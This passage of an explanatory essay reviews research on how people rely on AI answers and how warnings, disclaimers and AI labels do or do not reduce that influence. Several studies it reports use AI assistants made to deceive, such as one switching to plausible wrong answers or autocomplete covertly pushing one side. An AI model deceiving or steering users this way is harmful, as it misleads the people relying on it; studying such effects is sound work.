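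Differences between people suggest that more than one process was at work. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, which looks like ordinary trust. Those with higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were more likely to overrule the AI, so at least some participants were evaluating what they read. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) reports the researchers' view that surrender "is not inherently irrational", because a system that is more accurate than its user could give better results. "Surrender" is a reasonable name for the result, but it doesn't explain why people accepted the answers.

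### An assistant that began to deceive

Recording whether people check can show more about the process. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, with 917 participants who answered questions about short news videos. They answered three rounds of three questions, on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant. For some of those with the assistant, it was helpful in the first two rounds and then, without notice, gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

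The instructions described the assistant as a tool that had analysed the videos and could help people find information quickly. They contained no warning, and participants learned about the deception only at the end.

In the deceptive round, people answered 45 percent of questions about shorter videos and 60 percent of questions about longer ones without watching the relevant part. They got about 20 percent of these right, roughly 30 points worse than people who had no assistant and had not watched that part either. Among people who had watched the relevant part, the deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points. People chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways.

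Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 with a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none, so AI answers do not always produce the large rise in confidence that Marcoccia and colleagues found. That rise may depend on how unsure people are to begin with, since the film questions were very hard, while the answers to the questions in this study were in the videos.

The viewing records show that many people accepted answers without checking them, but they don't show that people had stopped thinking. The assistant had just done well for two rounds, and people asked it more and watched less as the experiment went on, as one would expect if its good answers had led them to trust it. Some also seem to have noticed the change when the assistant became deceptive. For shorter videos, people asked the assistant and then checked the video on 7.9 percent of questions when it was helpful and 15.7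 percent when it was deceptive. For longer videos, the shares were 9.9 and 13.8 percent.

None of these three studies of AI can separate trust from the kind of influence that Schultze and colleagues found, because participants had no reason to think that the AI's answers were useless. A repeat of Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 4 could separate them. All participants would earn or lose money on each answer, and half of those who saw the AI's answers would first learn that about nine in ten were wrong. Anyone who understood and believed this would expect to lose money by copying an answer. If this group's rate of "I don't know" responses returned to about 39 percent, as in the group without AI, misplaced trust would explain most of the original result. If many of them still gave the AI's answer, lowering their trust would not have been enough to prevent its influence.

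## Influence that survives a warning

People may follow advice they have good reason to doubt because they accepted it before the doubt could take effect. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people accept everything they read, at least for a moment, because accepting a statement is part of understanding it. Later research casts doubt on this theory, but there is better evidence that information keeps some of its influence after people learn it is false.

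### Belief by default

*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) contrasts two views of belief. In the view it attributes to Descartes, people hold an idea in mind without judging it, then accept or reject it. In the view it attributes to Spinoza, people accept an idea as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards. The paper compares Spinoza's view to a library that tags every novel and leaves non-fiction untagged, so a new novel looks like non-fiction until someone tags it.

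The argument has three premises: the mind marks false ideas but not true ones, it does so in a separate step after understanding them, and this step takes time and attention. If all three are correct, distraction should lead people to mistake false statements for true ones, but not true statements for false ones.

The experiment with supposed Hopi words, such as "Monishna", tested this prediction. On some trials, the 35 students had to press a button when a tone sounded, three-quarters of a second after the word "true" or "false" appeared. Later they tried to remember which sentences were true. They could also answer that they had received no information about a sentence or had never seen it.

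| What students remembered | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences as true | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences as false | 55% | 35% |
| False sentences as true | 21% | 33% |

Interruption affected memory only for the false sentences, as the theory predicts. But the most direct evidence that students believed false sentences, the rise from 21 to 33 percent, narrowly missed statistical significance. The rest of the 20-point fall in correct answers came from students who said they had received no information or had never seen the sentence. Each student saw only two interrupted false sentences.

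A second experiment is more relevant to warnings, because students sometimes learned that something was false before they saw it. They watched short clips of smiling men and read, before or after each clip, whether the man's happiness was real. Distraction reduced correct recognition of false smiles from 65 to 35 percent, and putting the label first made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that people cannot choose to treat information as false from the start. However, the analysis included only 18 students, and each had just one trial with both a distraction and an early "false" label, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of early labels. Jalbert and colleagues later found such a benefit for warnings about trivia.

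*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* tested only memory. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone tested whether false statements also affect decisions. Participants played the role of judge and read reports of robberies that mixed true and false statements (Marsh and Yang, 2017). The colour of the text showed which statements were false. Some participants also had to search for a digit on the screen. According to an essay on the website Read the Sequences, these distracted participants recommended an average of 11.15 years in prison when the false statements made the crime seem worse, and 5.83 years when they made it seem more excusable. Without the distraction, the averages were 7.03 and 6.03 years. So people who could pay full attention to the labels mostly managed to disregard the false statements.

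Other researchers have challenged the claim that people accept everything they understand. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov (2005) ran the experiments in which the effect disappeared for statements such as "Patrick is a good father". Someone who learns that this statement is false knows something about Patrick, but someone who learns that a Monishna is not a star still has no idea what a Monishna is. The students in the Hopi experiment may have struggled with the false sentences because knowing they were false left so little to remember. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann likewise point out that most of the evidence for Gilbert's theory comes from made-up facts, which people cannot compare with anything they know.

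In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. They published a full account in 2022. When statements were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than the reverse. When statements were implausible, people more often mistook true ones for false. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that people first accept everything they understand. The result suggests that people form a first impression of whether a statement is likely, and fall back on it when they can't remember the label. This could still be a problem with chatbots, because their wrong answers are usually plausible.

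### The continued influence effect

The *continued influence effect* is the effect information still has on a person's reasoning after they have been told it is false. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many people who remembered the correction still used the paint or gas to explain details of the fire, such as the thick smoke.

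*Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) describes a more serious case, in which some parents withheld vaccines from their children because of myths about vaccination. This contributed to a marked increase in preventable disease.

In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard found that people can also hold on to a belief about themselves after learning that the evidence for it was invented. Participants tried to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told them they had done very well or badly. The experimenters then explained that they had chosen these results at random in advance. Participants told they had done well still rated their ability higher than those told they had done badly.

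They may have kept the belief because they had found reasons for it. A student who thinks she is good at recognising real notes might remember that she reads a lot of novels and that friends confide in her. When she learns that her score was invented, these memories are still true and seem to explain a talent she has no evidence of having. In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues also explained to some participants how such beliefs persist, and this generally removed the false impression.

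Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang (2010) tested whether people could resist the continued influence effect if they knew about it beforehand. Before reading a news story that included a later correction, some participants received a detailed explanation of the effect. Others read only a reminder that the media do not always check facts before publishing. The detailed explanation reduced people's reliance on the corrected information but did not eliminate it, and the reminder was less effective. Combining the detailed explanation with a plausible alternative to the corrected information reduced the effect further, but some of it remained.

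Researchers have two main explanations for why corrections do not fully work. On the *memory account*, people store both the false information and the correction, but sometimes recall only the first. A question about smoke may remind someone of oil paint without reminding her that there wasn't any. On the *mental-model account*, people build a picture of how an event happened, and a correction removes part of it. Without the paint and gas, nothing explains the smoke. People dislike this gap, so they keep using the false explanation until they have a better one. This account explains why it helps to offer another cause, such as arson in the warehouse story.

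Continued influence can also be reasonable if people doubt the correction. *Don't believe them!* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) describes models in which information keeps its influence to the extent that people find it more reliable than the correction. If a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the correction is wrong and the closet did contain paint, she should still consider paint a possible cause.

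Ecker and colleagues also compared correcting a claim with discrediting its source. In their first experiment, 292 people read five invented news articles. In one, a researcher recommended a blood-pressure drug for menopause symptoms. Depending on the version, a gynaecologist then said the claim was false, that the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's manufacturer, or both. Discrediting the researcher reduced people's reliance on the claim, but correcting the claim worked better, and doing both worked best.

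However, even the version that only discredited the researcher told readers to disregard the claim, which a chatbot's notice doesn't do.

### The sleeper effect

A warning that works at first may stop working later. The *sleeper effect* occurs when a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time, as people forget the reason for distrust or stop connecting it with the message. Carl Hovland and colleagues described it in 1949, after finding that a wartime film had changed some opinions among American soldiers more after nine weeks than after five days.

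Suppose a woman reads a well-argued article in favour of a sleep supplement, then learns that the manufacturer wrote it. The arguments raise her opinion of the supplement by 10 points, and learning who wrote them lowers it by 9, so at first her opinion is only 1 point higher. A month later, 6 points of the increase remain but only 2 points of the decrease. Her opinion is now 4 points higher than before she read the article, although she has learned nothing new in the supplement's favour since.

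In a meta-analysis, G. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín (2004) found that people given a reason to distrust a message became more persuaded by it over time only when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had a strong effect at first. The increase was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for distrust after the message. Someone who knows from the start that a manufacturer wrote an article can look for flaws as she reads. If she learns this only at the end, she has already been persuaded, and she has to separately remember who wrote it to keep discounting the arguments.

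ChatGPT's notice poorly meets these conditions. Users can see it before they read an answer, and if it has little effect on how they judge the answer, there is little distrust to fade. The sleeper effect is more likely when someone reads a persuasive answer and then hears a convincing reason to doubt the chatbot. For example, a user who gets advice about supplements and then learns from a friend that the chatbot does badly on such questions may reject the advice at first but remember only the advice a month later. Unlike the illusory truth effect, the sleeper effect needs no repetition, and it can increase the influence of arguments a person has thought about carefully.

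### Deepfake confessions

A label that identifies a video as a deepfake, fabricated with AI, is a much stronger warning than a notice about possible mistakes. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on such labels, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, people in the United States watched John Carter, a fictional local official, admit to taking a bribe in what looked like a secret recording. In the third, people in the United Kingdom watched Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confess to eating meat. The researchers made a deepfake and a real version of each video, with actors reading the same script.

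Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. The table shows how many people thought Carter or Palmer was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment and video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, deepfake | not tested | not tested | 53% |
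| 2, deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| 2, real | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| 3, deepfake | 88% | not tested | 56% |
| 3, real | 83% | not tested | 79% |

The first two experiments also had control groups, who watched the real video with slot machine noise covering the confession. Only 12 and 10 percent of them thought Carter was guilty because of what they had seen.

Participants also rated guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the second experiment, the average rating was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 among those who saw it with the specific warning, and −0.29 in the control group. The specific warning therefore removed a little over 60 percent of the video's effect. The general warning lowered the average to 0.73, which was not significantly different from the result with the specific warning, even though it did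 not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake. With only 34 to 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two warnings.

Both warnings also lowered the average guilt rating for the real confession, from 2.18 to 1.49 with the general warning and to 1.29 with the specific one, which was false in this case. A guilty official could therefore benefit from claiming that a real recording is a deepfake.

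Many participants who said they believed the video was fake still relied on it. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who had read the warning thought the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. In the third experiment, 15 of the 30 people who accepted the label judged Palmer guilty for the same reason.

Some viewers who accepted the label may not have been sure that the confession was fake. The researchers grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together when analysing people's explanations, and a viewer who thinks a confession is only maybe fake has some reason to suspect the person who confessed. If such doubts explained the result, people who accepted the label should have given lower guilt ratings than those who didn't. In the third experiment they did, averaging 0.67, while the published averages imply about 1.6 for those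 who didn't accept it. But in the first experiment, those who accepted the label gave the same average rating, 0.87, as everyone who had read it, so doubt about the label is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The fictional setting is a more serious problem. Film audiences know that a murder on screen didn't happen, but still call the character a murderer. Some participants may have judged Carter the same way, as a character in a story about a corrupt official. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in people's written explanations, but acknowledge that they cannot rule it out. The third experiment also had no control group, so it is unclear how guilty Palmer would have seemed to people who had not heard her confess.

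*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness naming a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and "likely to be false" made the politician seem less guilty, but people who read the warning still rated him guiltier than people who saw no video did.

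In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Participants thought the politician was less guilty when the voiceover discredited the witness, but discrediting her did not make the warning more effective. Even together, the discrediting introduction and the warning only halved the video's effect, compared with the respected doctor and no warning.

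Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the accusation because they had no other explanation of who was driving. This fits the mental-model account, since discrediting the accusation still leaves the driver unidentified. The suggestion is less convincing for Carter, because his confession was the only sign of a bribe and without it there was no crime to explain.

Fuller explanations may work better than labels. *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025) found that deepfakes about invented political scandals gave some people false memories and in some cases reduced their intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 percent. A follow-up study with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories after the researchers had debriefed them. However, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are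 fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which fact-checks did not fully undo the damage to politicians' reputations.

### Biased autocomplete

An AI that helps people write can also influence them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays about public issues. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had instructed it to favour one side.

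In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. As they typed, an AI assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the suggested position than those of people who wrote without help. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions.

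In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier to measure how much each person's views changed. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote without it did not shift. Some participants read a warning that the assistant was biased before they started, and others learned about the bias afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

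The warning may have failed partly because people did not recognise the bias when they saw it. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". The article likens the warning to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. But in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says the team told people the AI was biased. Unlike ChatGPT's notice, this gave participants a reason to distrust the assistant.

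A shift in opinion is not necessarily a mistake. One of the AI's suggestions was that the death penalty violates the US constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A reader can find this argument convincing while knowing that the AI was instructed to argue for one side, because the warning doesn't show that the argument is bad. But the warning does give her a reason to look for opposing arguments. If she doesn't, she may become more confident than the evidence justifies, as she might with a sycophantic chatbot that supplies only examples that fit her guess.

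To test whether the arguments alone explained the shift, Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave another group in the first experiment a list of the AI's arguments before the writing task. The list had less influence than the autocomplete suggestions. The researchers conclude that part of the assistant's influence came from leading people to include biased views in their own writing.

Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on several ways this could happen. People may change their opinion to match what they wrote, infer their opinion from it, or have the AI's arguments fresh in their minds when they answer the survey. The experiments were not designed to distinguish among these possibilities.

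The comparison with the list also doesn't isolate the effect of writing. People saw the list once, before they started, whereas the suggestions appeared repeatedly while they were deciding what to say next. Timing and repetition could explain some of the difference. So could attention, since a writer has to read a suggestion to decide whether to accept it but can skim a list. Some people shifted without accepting any suggestions, so copying the AI's words was not necessary, though they may have expressed its ideas in their own words.

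### How far this applies to chatbot advice

Chatbot advice is usually text, but this may not make it much less influential than video. Murphy and colleagues found that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than simple text at creating false memories. A larger difference is that a deepfake label identifies a particular video as fabricated, so relying on that video is harder to defend than relying on a chatbot's answer after a general warning.

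The experiments also asked for opinions about fictional people or public issues, and participants faced no consequences for being wrong. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine has more reason to act on a warning. The results show that information can still affect what people think after a warning, but they do not show how often that influence would lead someone to take a tablet they had been told was unsafe.

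When the man with the cold took the decongestant, nobody had told him that the chatbot's answer was false, so he was not showing the continued influence effect. The effect could matter if a pharmacist later corrected the answer. On the memory account, he might remember next winter the chatbot's claim that the combination is safe, but forget what the pharmacist said. On the mental-model account, the pharmacist should do more than tell him that the chatbot was wrong. She could explain that decongestants can raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, and suggest something else for his blocked nose, so that he has another answer to remember in place of the chatbot's.

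The autocomplete experiments apply more directly to people who write with a chatbot than to people who ask it a factual question. The woman who quarrelled with her sister might ask a chatbot to help her write a message about it. If the chatbot suggests sentences that blame the sister, the woman could come to believe them as she writes, even if she deletes the harshest ones before sending it.

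## What disclaimers and AI labels change

Companies attached disclaimers to doubtful claims long before chatbots existed. In the United States, a company that advertises a dietary supplement as good for the joints or the memory must add that the product is "not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease". Mutual fund advertisements include a reminder that past performance does not guarantee future results, and psychic hotlines describe their readings as "for entertainment purposes only".

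In 2010, Molly Mercer, Alan Palmiter and Ahmed Taha tested the mutual fund disclaimer. People who saw an advertisement about a fund's high past returns were just as willing to invest with the standard disclaimer as without it, and they expected equally high returns. A stronger disclaimer, saying that high returns generally don't persist, lowered both their willingness to invest and the returns they expected. The standard disclaimer only denies a guarantee that few investors would have assumed anyway. The stronger one contradicts the advertisement's suggestion that a fund that did well will do well again.

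ChatGPT's notice is closer to the standard wording. Few users think a chatbot never errs, so a reminder that it can make mistakes contradicts little of what they believe about the answer they are reading.

### The ChatGPT notice and a misleading article

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared this notice with stronger warnings in two experiments with 1,223 people in the United States. In the first experiment, most of the 603 participants read an article supporting trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT had been told to write a one-sided article, and the byline named either ChatGPT or a human author. A comparison group read about a retiring radio host.

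Some of the people who saw ChatGPT's name first read a passage discrediting the source, on the grounds that AI systems reproduce human biases and cannot tell accurate from inaccurate information. Others saw ChatGPT's notice after the article, and another group read a passage praising AI beforehand. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated how much they agreed with seven statements about trickle-down economics and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

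The article made people more favourable to trickle-down economics, and the name on it made no significant difference. Neither the notice nor the praise had a significant effect on trust in AI or on agreement with the article's position. Discrediting the source lowered trust in AI, but people agreed with the article about as much as those who read no warning.

Spearing and colleagues suspected that these readers had become suspicious but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws, so they added a debunking to the second experiment, which had 620 people and a new article. The article's seven arguments included invented evidence, such as findings presented by a nonexistent professor at a conference that never took place. The debunking followed the article and consisted of a statement that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and a summary of the main criticisms of the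 theory. This is close to an item-specific correction, but it did not address the seven arguments one by one.

If the groups were the same size, the published test statistics give a rough estimate of how much of the article's effect each text removed.

| What people read along with the ChatGPT article | Share of the article's effect removed | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: ChatGPT's notice, after the article | about 10% | No |
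| Experiment 1: discrediting, before the article | about 11% | No |
| Experiment 2: discrediting, before the article | about 30% | No |
| Experiment 2: debunking, after the article | about 43% | Yes |
| Experiment 2: both | about 76% | Yes |

Spearing and colleagues conclude that only the combination eliminated the article's influence, because people who read both texts did not agree with the article significantly more than the comparison group did. But about a quarter of the effect may have remained, and groups of roughly 100 people are too small to detect an effect of that size.

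Debunking also looks better than discrediting in the table, but the difference was not significant. Discrediting may have a real effect that the experiments were too small to confirm. *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* reports an experiment with 400 people and a misleading AI-written article about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Explaining how AI can mislead did reduce the article's influence, and adding an educational activity reduced it further, though neither removed it completely.

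The first experiment put ChatGPT's notice at a disadvantage in two ways. The notice asks people to check important information, but participants went straight from the article to a puzzle and a questionnaire, so they had little chance to check anything. The notice also came after the article, whereas the discrediting passage came before it, and Jalbert and colleagues had found that late warnings did not reduce belief in repeated trivia claims. However, each page stayed on the screen for a minimum time, so participants were more likely to read the notice than someone who sees it every day.

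### General warnings and error rates

The result matches that of Kıyak and colleagues' trial with medical students and fits the wider evidence. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that, of the measures they reviewed, general warnings are among the easiest for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

Some general warnings reduce reliance on advice, but that may not help people use it well. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people solved logic problems or estimated quantities with advice from a language model. Bo's team tested three measures, including a permanent disclaimer. All three reduced misplaced reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at telling when to rely on the model.

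Even people trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Physicians who were offered suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who were offered suggestions without them. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

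The best evidence for warnings comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants played clinicians who decided whether tissue samples were diseased by judging whether each had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same 60/40 split between the two colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

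In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80 percent were correct. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, some participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the mix that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | What people read | Errors with AI | Errors after the AI was off |
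|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from their first experiment that a stated error rate protects people better than the equivalent accuracy rate. The group averages differed in that direction, but not significantly. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier work by Kim and Song, who found that people accepted less advice when they knew the AI's performance, whether it was stated as 80 percent accuracy or 20 percent error. Telling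 people how often an AI is right or wrong may therefore help, and the choice between the two framings may matter little. Vicente and Matute's first experiment tested no other rate, such as 50 percent, so it cannot show whether people rely less on an AI as its stated accuracy falls.

Knowing the AI's error rate was apparently not enough to keep students from following its wrong advice. At the end, students who had received no information estimated that the AI was wrong 22 percent of the time, which was closer to the true rate of 17 percent than either informed group's estimate. Yet these students had followed its wrong advice most often.

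The general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment. In the third, it made no significant difference while people had the AI's advice. Vicente and Matute argue that it still helped once the advice was gone, because the unwarned group then differed significantly from people who had never had AI advice, and the warned group did not. This is weak support, since the difference between the warned and unwarned groups (15 versus 24 percent) was not itself significant.

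This task should have suited warnings well. People who worked alone got the critical samples right 96 percent of the time, so anyone suspicious could look at the cells and see that the AI was wrong. Ignoring the AI also had no downside, and in the first experiment the warned students did as well as the others on samples where its advice was correct. The readers of the economics article could not find the errors this way, and neither could the man with the cold. Even if the notice had made him suspicious, he could not have told from the answer whether a decongestant was safe with his tablets.

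A chatbot's tone may also affect trust more than a warning about its limits. In a 2024 online study by Luise Metzger and colleagues, 594 people judged a mock-up chatbot. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot might give faulty information did not change their trust, but an authoritative style raised it. People who trusted the chatbot more also had more favourable attitudes towards the subject of the conversation afterwards.

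Blanchard and colleagues point out that none of the studies they reviewed compared how people treat different kinds of content. People may already be more careful with a chatbot's medical answers than with its recipes, but this research cannot show whether they are.

### Warnings that people stop noticing

Most of these experiments showed a warning once or a few times, whereas a regular ChatGPT user may see the notice thousands of times. *Warning fatigue* is the loss of attention to a warning after repeated exposure. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply when a warning appeared a second time and fell further with more repetitions.

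If the same happens with AI disclaimers, experiments with new participants overestimate how much a disclaimer affects regular users. But people who no longer look at a warning may still remember it. The man with the cold could probably have recited ChatGPT's notice. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to follow people over weeks of ordinary use and compare how often they check answers at the beginning and end.

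The evidence in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) is too weak to support its claims that people develop warning fatigue and that disclaimers make them overconfident in AI. The 52 participants, most of whom had a master's degree, each rated about ten short texts on finance, medicine or AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top.

Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much "the disclaimer" had influenced them, even for texts that had none. The average was 3.12 without a disclaimer and 3.40 with the most influential version, so the question mostly measured something else. Placement had no significant effect. The claim about fatigue is based on the AI texts, where the banner disclaimer scored 3.11, only 0.01 points lower than no disclaimer.

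The claim about overconfidence rests on written comments, including one from a participant who thought the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The results include no comparison of trust with and without a disclaimer, which would test the claim directly. Research on conflicts of interest has found that admitting a weakness can make an adviser seem more honest, but this study does not show that AI disclaimers have that effect.

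### Labels that state who wrote a text

An "AI-written" label identifies the source of a text but doesn't indicate how reliable it is. The label works as a warning only for readers who already think AI is unreliable, and it may reassure readers who think AI is reliable.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI labels with 1,601 Americans. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote messages in favour of four policies that few people have firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each participant read one message, which was labelled as the work of an expert AI model, labelled as the work of a human policy expert, or left unlabelled.

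On average, the messages moved people's support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this shift by only 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error from −1.73 to 1.96. Most participants noticed the label, since 94.6 percent of those shown it believed that an AI wrote the message. The label also did not significantly change how accurate they thought the message was.

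This is strong evidence that the label had little effect on how persuasive these messages were, but the result may not hold for a plain label on a misleading text. The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so people who were persuaded had not been misled. The label also called the model an expert, which may have offset any distrust of AI. However, Spearing and colleagues found no significant difference between a ChatGPT byline and a human one.

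Other experiments have found that AI labels make people think a text is less accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports this effect but only limited others. Spearing and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought news headlines were less accurate when they had an AI label, whether the headlines were true or false.

In a 2026 experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made correct science posts less credible and false ones more credible. According to The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*, participants rated eight short posts in the style of the Chinese social network Sina Weibo, on topics such as food safety and heart health. Lin and Zhang suggest that the label triggered the machine heuristic, which made bare claims seem objective,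 but that readers still wanted a human expert for explanations that needed nuance. With only eight posts, however, oddities in one or two could have produced much of this result.

### The cost to true information

When most of what people read is true, a warning that makes them doubt everything can do more harm than good. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) looked for such blanket doubt among 897 Canadian adults. Some watched a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to create political disinformation. Others watched one about using the same tools to make art, and a control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news items, four genuine and four made with AI, and judged whether each event had happened.

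People who had watched the disinformation video called more items fake than the control group did, and this was equally true of genuine and false news. The effect was small, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of calling an item fake to about 54 percent. The video did not make people better at telling the two apart, and all groups did only slightly better than chance. It gave viewers a reason to doubt news but no advice on how to recognise false news.

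In earlier experiments, warnings also lowered belief in true trivia and in a genuine video confession. A disclaimer's effect can also depend on readers' politics. Spearing and colleagues describe a study by Kreps and colleagues in which a disclaimer made a story less credible to Democrats only when the story suited their views, and to Republicans only when it did not suit theirs.

Readers may also learn less from a text they know an AI wrote. *The Disclosure Dilemma* reports an experiment in which 1,500 people read a public health message. Those who saw a label at the start disclosing that an AI had written it found the message less credible and retained 17 percent less information. But those who found out only afterwards lost considerable trust in the organisation behind it. A health agency that uses AI therefore has a good reason to disclose it, even though some readers will take in less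 of its advice.

### How often chatbots add their own disclaimers

Besides the fixed notice on the screen, a model can write a disclaimer into its answer. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, measured how often this happens with mental health questions. They wrote 19 short case descriptions, each in the voice of a clinician, a worried relative or the person concerned, and asked 41 models from eight developers what they would recommend. They collected 35,055 answers and used another language model to classify them.

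| Voice of the question | Answer advised seeing a professional | Answer disclaimed being qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 66% | 6% |
| Relative or person concerned | 95% | 14% |
| All answers | 85% | 11% |

The 85 percent figure may be somewhat high. When people classified a sample of the answers, they found advice to see a professional in 74 percent, compared with 85 percent when the classifying model labeled the same sample. The researchers also queried the models directly rather than through the companies' apps, so the figures exclude any notice an app would display.

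Models varied widely in how often their answers included a disclaimer that they were not qualified. Twenty-one models included one in fewer than 2 percent of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91 percent. Flathers and colleagues found no clear trend across developers or generations of models. These disclaimers were most common in answers about medication, appearing in 21 percent of them.

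Advice to see a professional is more useful than a statement that the author is not a doctor, because it tells people what to do. But when 95 percent of answers to the public include it, it can't help people tell which problems need a doctor. Some of the people in the study's cases may not have needed a professional, such as someone widowed three weeks earlier and someone under ordinary stress. People who receive the same advice about every complaint may learn to skip it, just as they skip the notice on the screen. The study recorded only what the models wrote, so it does not show whether anyone would have followed the advice.

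### What disclaimers do in law

A disclaimer that changes nobody's behaviour can still be useful to the company that displays it. In many legal systems, someone who sues over misleading information has to show that it was reasonable to rely on it. The company can argue that this was unreasonable because it had warned the user to check the information. It can make this argument even if the user paid no attention to the warning.

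How far this protects companies is uncertain. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, published elsewhere on its website, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. As Blanchard and colleagues recount, the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the information on its website. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

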